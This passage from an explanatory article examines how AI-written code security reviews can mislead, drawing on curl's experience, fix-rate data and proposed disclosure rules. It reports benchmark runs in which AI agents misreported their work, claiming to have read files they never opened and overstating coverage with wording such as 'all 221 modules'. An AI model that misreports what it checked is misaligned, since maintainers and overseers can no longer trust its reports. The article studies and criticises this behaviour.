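Subagents made the reviews more thorough, but incomplete reviews were even less likely to come with a warning. The share of all runs with a misleading report still fell, from 46% to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

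A good reviewer doesn't always need to open every file. Someone asked for the main risks in a billing service, for example, may reasonably search for dangerous operations and read only the surrounding code. This is some reason not to count the 213 silent runs as misleading, since an agent can leave files out for good reasons and forget to say so. It doesn't excuse the 409 runs in which the agent claimed to have read files it never opened.

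The researchers also used a model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether the wording of each report admitted, ignored or denied the gap. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had denied the gap or only failed to mention it. This shows that the judge was consistent, although people might classify some reports differently.

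The 67.9% figure applies to these five tasks and is not a general rate for code reviews. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards reports that look finished, but they did not test this explanation.

### "No findings, so the code is clean"

An empty report proves that code has no bugs of a certain kind only if the analysis is sound for that code and that kind of bug. Otherwise it only changes the odds:

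odds of a bug afterwards = odds before × P(empty report | bug) / P(empty report | no bug)

For a sound analysis, P(empty report | bug) is 0, so an empty report reduces the odds of a bug to zero. If an analysis instead raises no false alarms and has a 52% chance of finding the bug (BugStone-E2E's recall on wolfSSL), an empty report multiplies the odds by 0.48. A reader who thought a bug 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1) would then consider it 66% likely. If the agent never opened the file with the bug, the empty report doesn't change the odds.

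A nearly empty report can mislead even when it is unusually careful, as a scan of curl shows. On 6 May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's model Mythos used it to examine curl's 178,000 lines of code. *curl security review log* (2026), which Stenberg later posted under the username bagder, identifies the exact version and lists every area examined, including those where the model found nothing. The model read about 64,000 lines one by one and searched the rest for known patterns. The summary of this first phase includes the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", and the checklist marks the main HTTP/2 file as clean, apart from a minor leak and a suggestion for hardening.

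Two weeks later, a researcher at the security company Aisle reported a use-after-free bug in curl's HTTP/2 support. Curl's advisory *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) dates the bug back to version 7.88.0, so it was in the code that Mythos scanned. Curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes another HTTP/2 use-after-free, present since version 7.44.0. Both bugs are low severity and require rarely used features, and the faulty lines may be outside the file that the model marked as clean. Still, the summary covered only one phase of one search, and a reader who took it as a statement about curl would have been wrong. A later phase of the same scan even reported a possible double free, another memory error.

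The photo site shows how to word an empty report so that it claims only what the scan checked. A typical version might be "I reviewed the whole codebase and found no security vulnerabilities." A more accurate version could be:

- This was one scan of the version of 2 December.
- The parser read 39 of the site's 40 files. It could not read the template for the search results page.
- The scan looked for untrusted text that reaches a database query, a web page, a saved file or a shell command. It did not look for unsafe outgoing requests or missing ownership checks.
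- It followed data only within single functions.
- It dismissed three candidates: the caption on the photo page because of `escape_html`, and the file name in the disk and thumbnail operations because of `clean_name`. Nobody ran a test to confirm these dismissals.
- Within these limits, the scan found no bugs.

The site has four real bugs, each hidden by one of these limits. Flow 2 ends in the unread template, and flow 6 is an outgoing request. Flow 1 passes from one function to another. Flow 5 is the thumbnail command, which the model wrongly dismissed. The second version has no more findings than the first, but its reader knows where to look next.

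### "The finding disappeared, so someone fixed it"

A finding can disappear from the next report even if nobody has touched the code, because a model's verdicts vary between runs. Changes to the scan can have the same effect. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, points out that a company can appear to fix a larger share of its known flaws by scanning less code, retiring a tool or raising the confidence a finding needs. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs more than the two reports:

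| Why the finding may be gone | How to check |
|---|---|
| someone repaired the code | run the old witness on both versions |
| the model changed its verdict by chance | scan the old version several more times |
| the scan covered less code or used a stricter threshold | compare the settings of the two scans |
| the finding has a new line number or description | look for the same function in the new report |
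| the repair blocks only the known witness | try variations of the witness |

The last case is easy to miss. Suppose the photo site's developers change `clean_name` to delete semicolons because of the file name `cat.jpg;reboot`. The old witness then no longer works, and a model may accept the new guard. But `cat.jpg|reboot` still runs the attacker's command, because a vertical bar also separates commands.

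Incomplete repairs happen in real software too. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The Mythos scan of curl reported a possible case. In 2023, curl's developers added a check to stop a transfer from reusing a connection opened with a different SSH key (a file that proves a user's identity). According to the review log, both keys are always blank when the check compares them, so it always finds a match. In a test, a transfer with an unauthorised key succeeded by reusing an earlier transfer's connection. Curl's team accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities the scan reported, so this may not count as a security flaw, but the test suggests that the repair was not working.

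### "These are all the instances"

After finding one bug, a model may add that it has found every similar one. On the photo site, it might report flow 5 and state that the thumbnail code is the only place where a file name reaches a command line. The reader should treat the reported instances as examples unless a program listed the calls that can run a command and the model judged each one.

The word "all" can also refer to something weaker than a review. In one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and it missed a planted defect in one of those. Enumerating and compiling files shows only that the agent knows they exist and that the compiler accepts them.

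Maintainers see the results of incomplete lists. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers immediately use AI tools to search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public, partly in the hope that more people will spot related problems before a release.

### What maintainers receive

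The AI-written reports sent to curl have changed a great deal over time and include some of the worst and best examples. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019, and according to Stenberg, the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Over 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as many poor AI-written reports came in. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had not seen a comparable rise in reports.

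The quality of reports improved sharply from March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore", even though almost every report now involves AI. In May, he described the reports as better than ever, but they were averaging more than one a day. The maintainers were so overloaded that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July. By November, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

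AI tools have also clearly helped curl. Stenberg credits three of them with prompting between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and considers AI-based analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier kind. In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects for free, found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Under very specific conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg called both the report and the environment "awesome". Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

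The same scanner's next report was more mixed. On 5 November, curl received a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports, of 45 |
|---|---|
| vulnerability | 5 |
| ordinary bug | 36 |
| not a bug | 3 |
| completely wrong | 1 |

The report's precision was 91% for bugs of any kind and 11% for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. In the completely wrong case, the suggested change would have created the vulnerability described in the report.

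Other projects have also had good experiences. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Mozilla's account of 271 bugs that Mythos found for Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had built the model into its own process for generating tests, removing duplicates and checking patches, so its developers were not just handed a long list from outside. Lbath and colleagues say that 97% of one set of reports sent to wolfSSL proved correct.

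Flaws take time to fix even when the reports are correct, as Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models shows. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). In the same month, Lbath and colleagues counted 629 fixes among 5,087 reports from Anthropic. The share of fixed flaws is 4% by the first count and 12% by the second. The totals are almost identical, so the difference probably comes from different count dates or different definitions of "fixed".

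A low fix rate doesn't show that the unfixed reports are false. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic sent them, compared with 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports, had 82 of its 87 fixed. Lbath and colleagues warn that these programmes also differ in the software they cover and the age of their reports. Syzbot, an older automated tester of the Linux kernel, had a low rate too, with developers fixing only 26% of its reports within 90 days.

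### What a report should disclose

Several of these authors propose ways to make reports easier to judge. Their proposals fit together because each one addresses a different gap:

| What to disclose | Who proposes it | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| exact version and areas checked, including those with no findings | the approach of the curl review log | treating unexamined code as clean |
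| tools, settings and scope of the scan | Sistany | taking a narrower scan for progress |
| number of programs scanned and reports produced | Lbath and colleagues | judging a tool by its best results |
| separate counts of candidates, confirmed vulnerabilities and accepted fixes | the categories of Pesoli and colleagues | counting suspicions as vulnerabilities |
| a program that reproduces the bug, and the versions affected | Stenberg | accepting a plausible argument as proof |

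The description of the settings should include the number of runs and how the results were combined, because repeated scans report places that a single scan misses. The report should also give the raw and confirmed counts together and say who confirmed the findings. Mythos reported five "confirmed vulnerabilities" in curl, of which curl's security team accepted one.

The list of files should come from the agent scaffold, not from the model. The scaffold handles every request to open a file, so it can record which lines the model received. OverclaimBench used such records to expose false claims, and a report could include them from the start. Some agents can describe their own coverage well. In one run on the proof task, Claude Opus 5 named the groups of proofs it had read line by line and described 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report. But that was the exception among incomplete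 reviews, and a reader can't tell from the wording alone which reports describe their coverage accurately.

The report should state each finding's claim separately from its evidence, since a model's verdict, a crash in a test program and an attack on the real software support a claim to very different degrees. In the Mythos scan of curl, the model could list a finding only after it had traced the dangerous value to outside input, looked for earlier checks, ruled out protection by the value's type, shown that the code could run and stated the exact consequence. The log records rejected candidates with the reasons, so a reader can check those decisions too.

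Disclosing more can make a report harder to use. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are far too long, however simple or complex the bug, and asks reporters to begin with a few sentences in their own words explaining the problem and its consequences. Coverage records and rejected candidates can go in a separate file. Sistany says that figures reported without a declared scope are easy to manipulate, so buyers and auditors should check the scan's settings first.

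There is still little evidence on how well such rules work. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programmes that require proof with every report, but no measurements of that requirement's effect.
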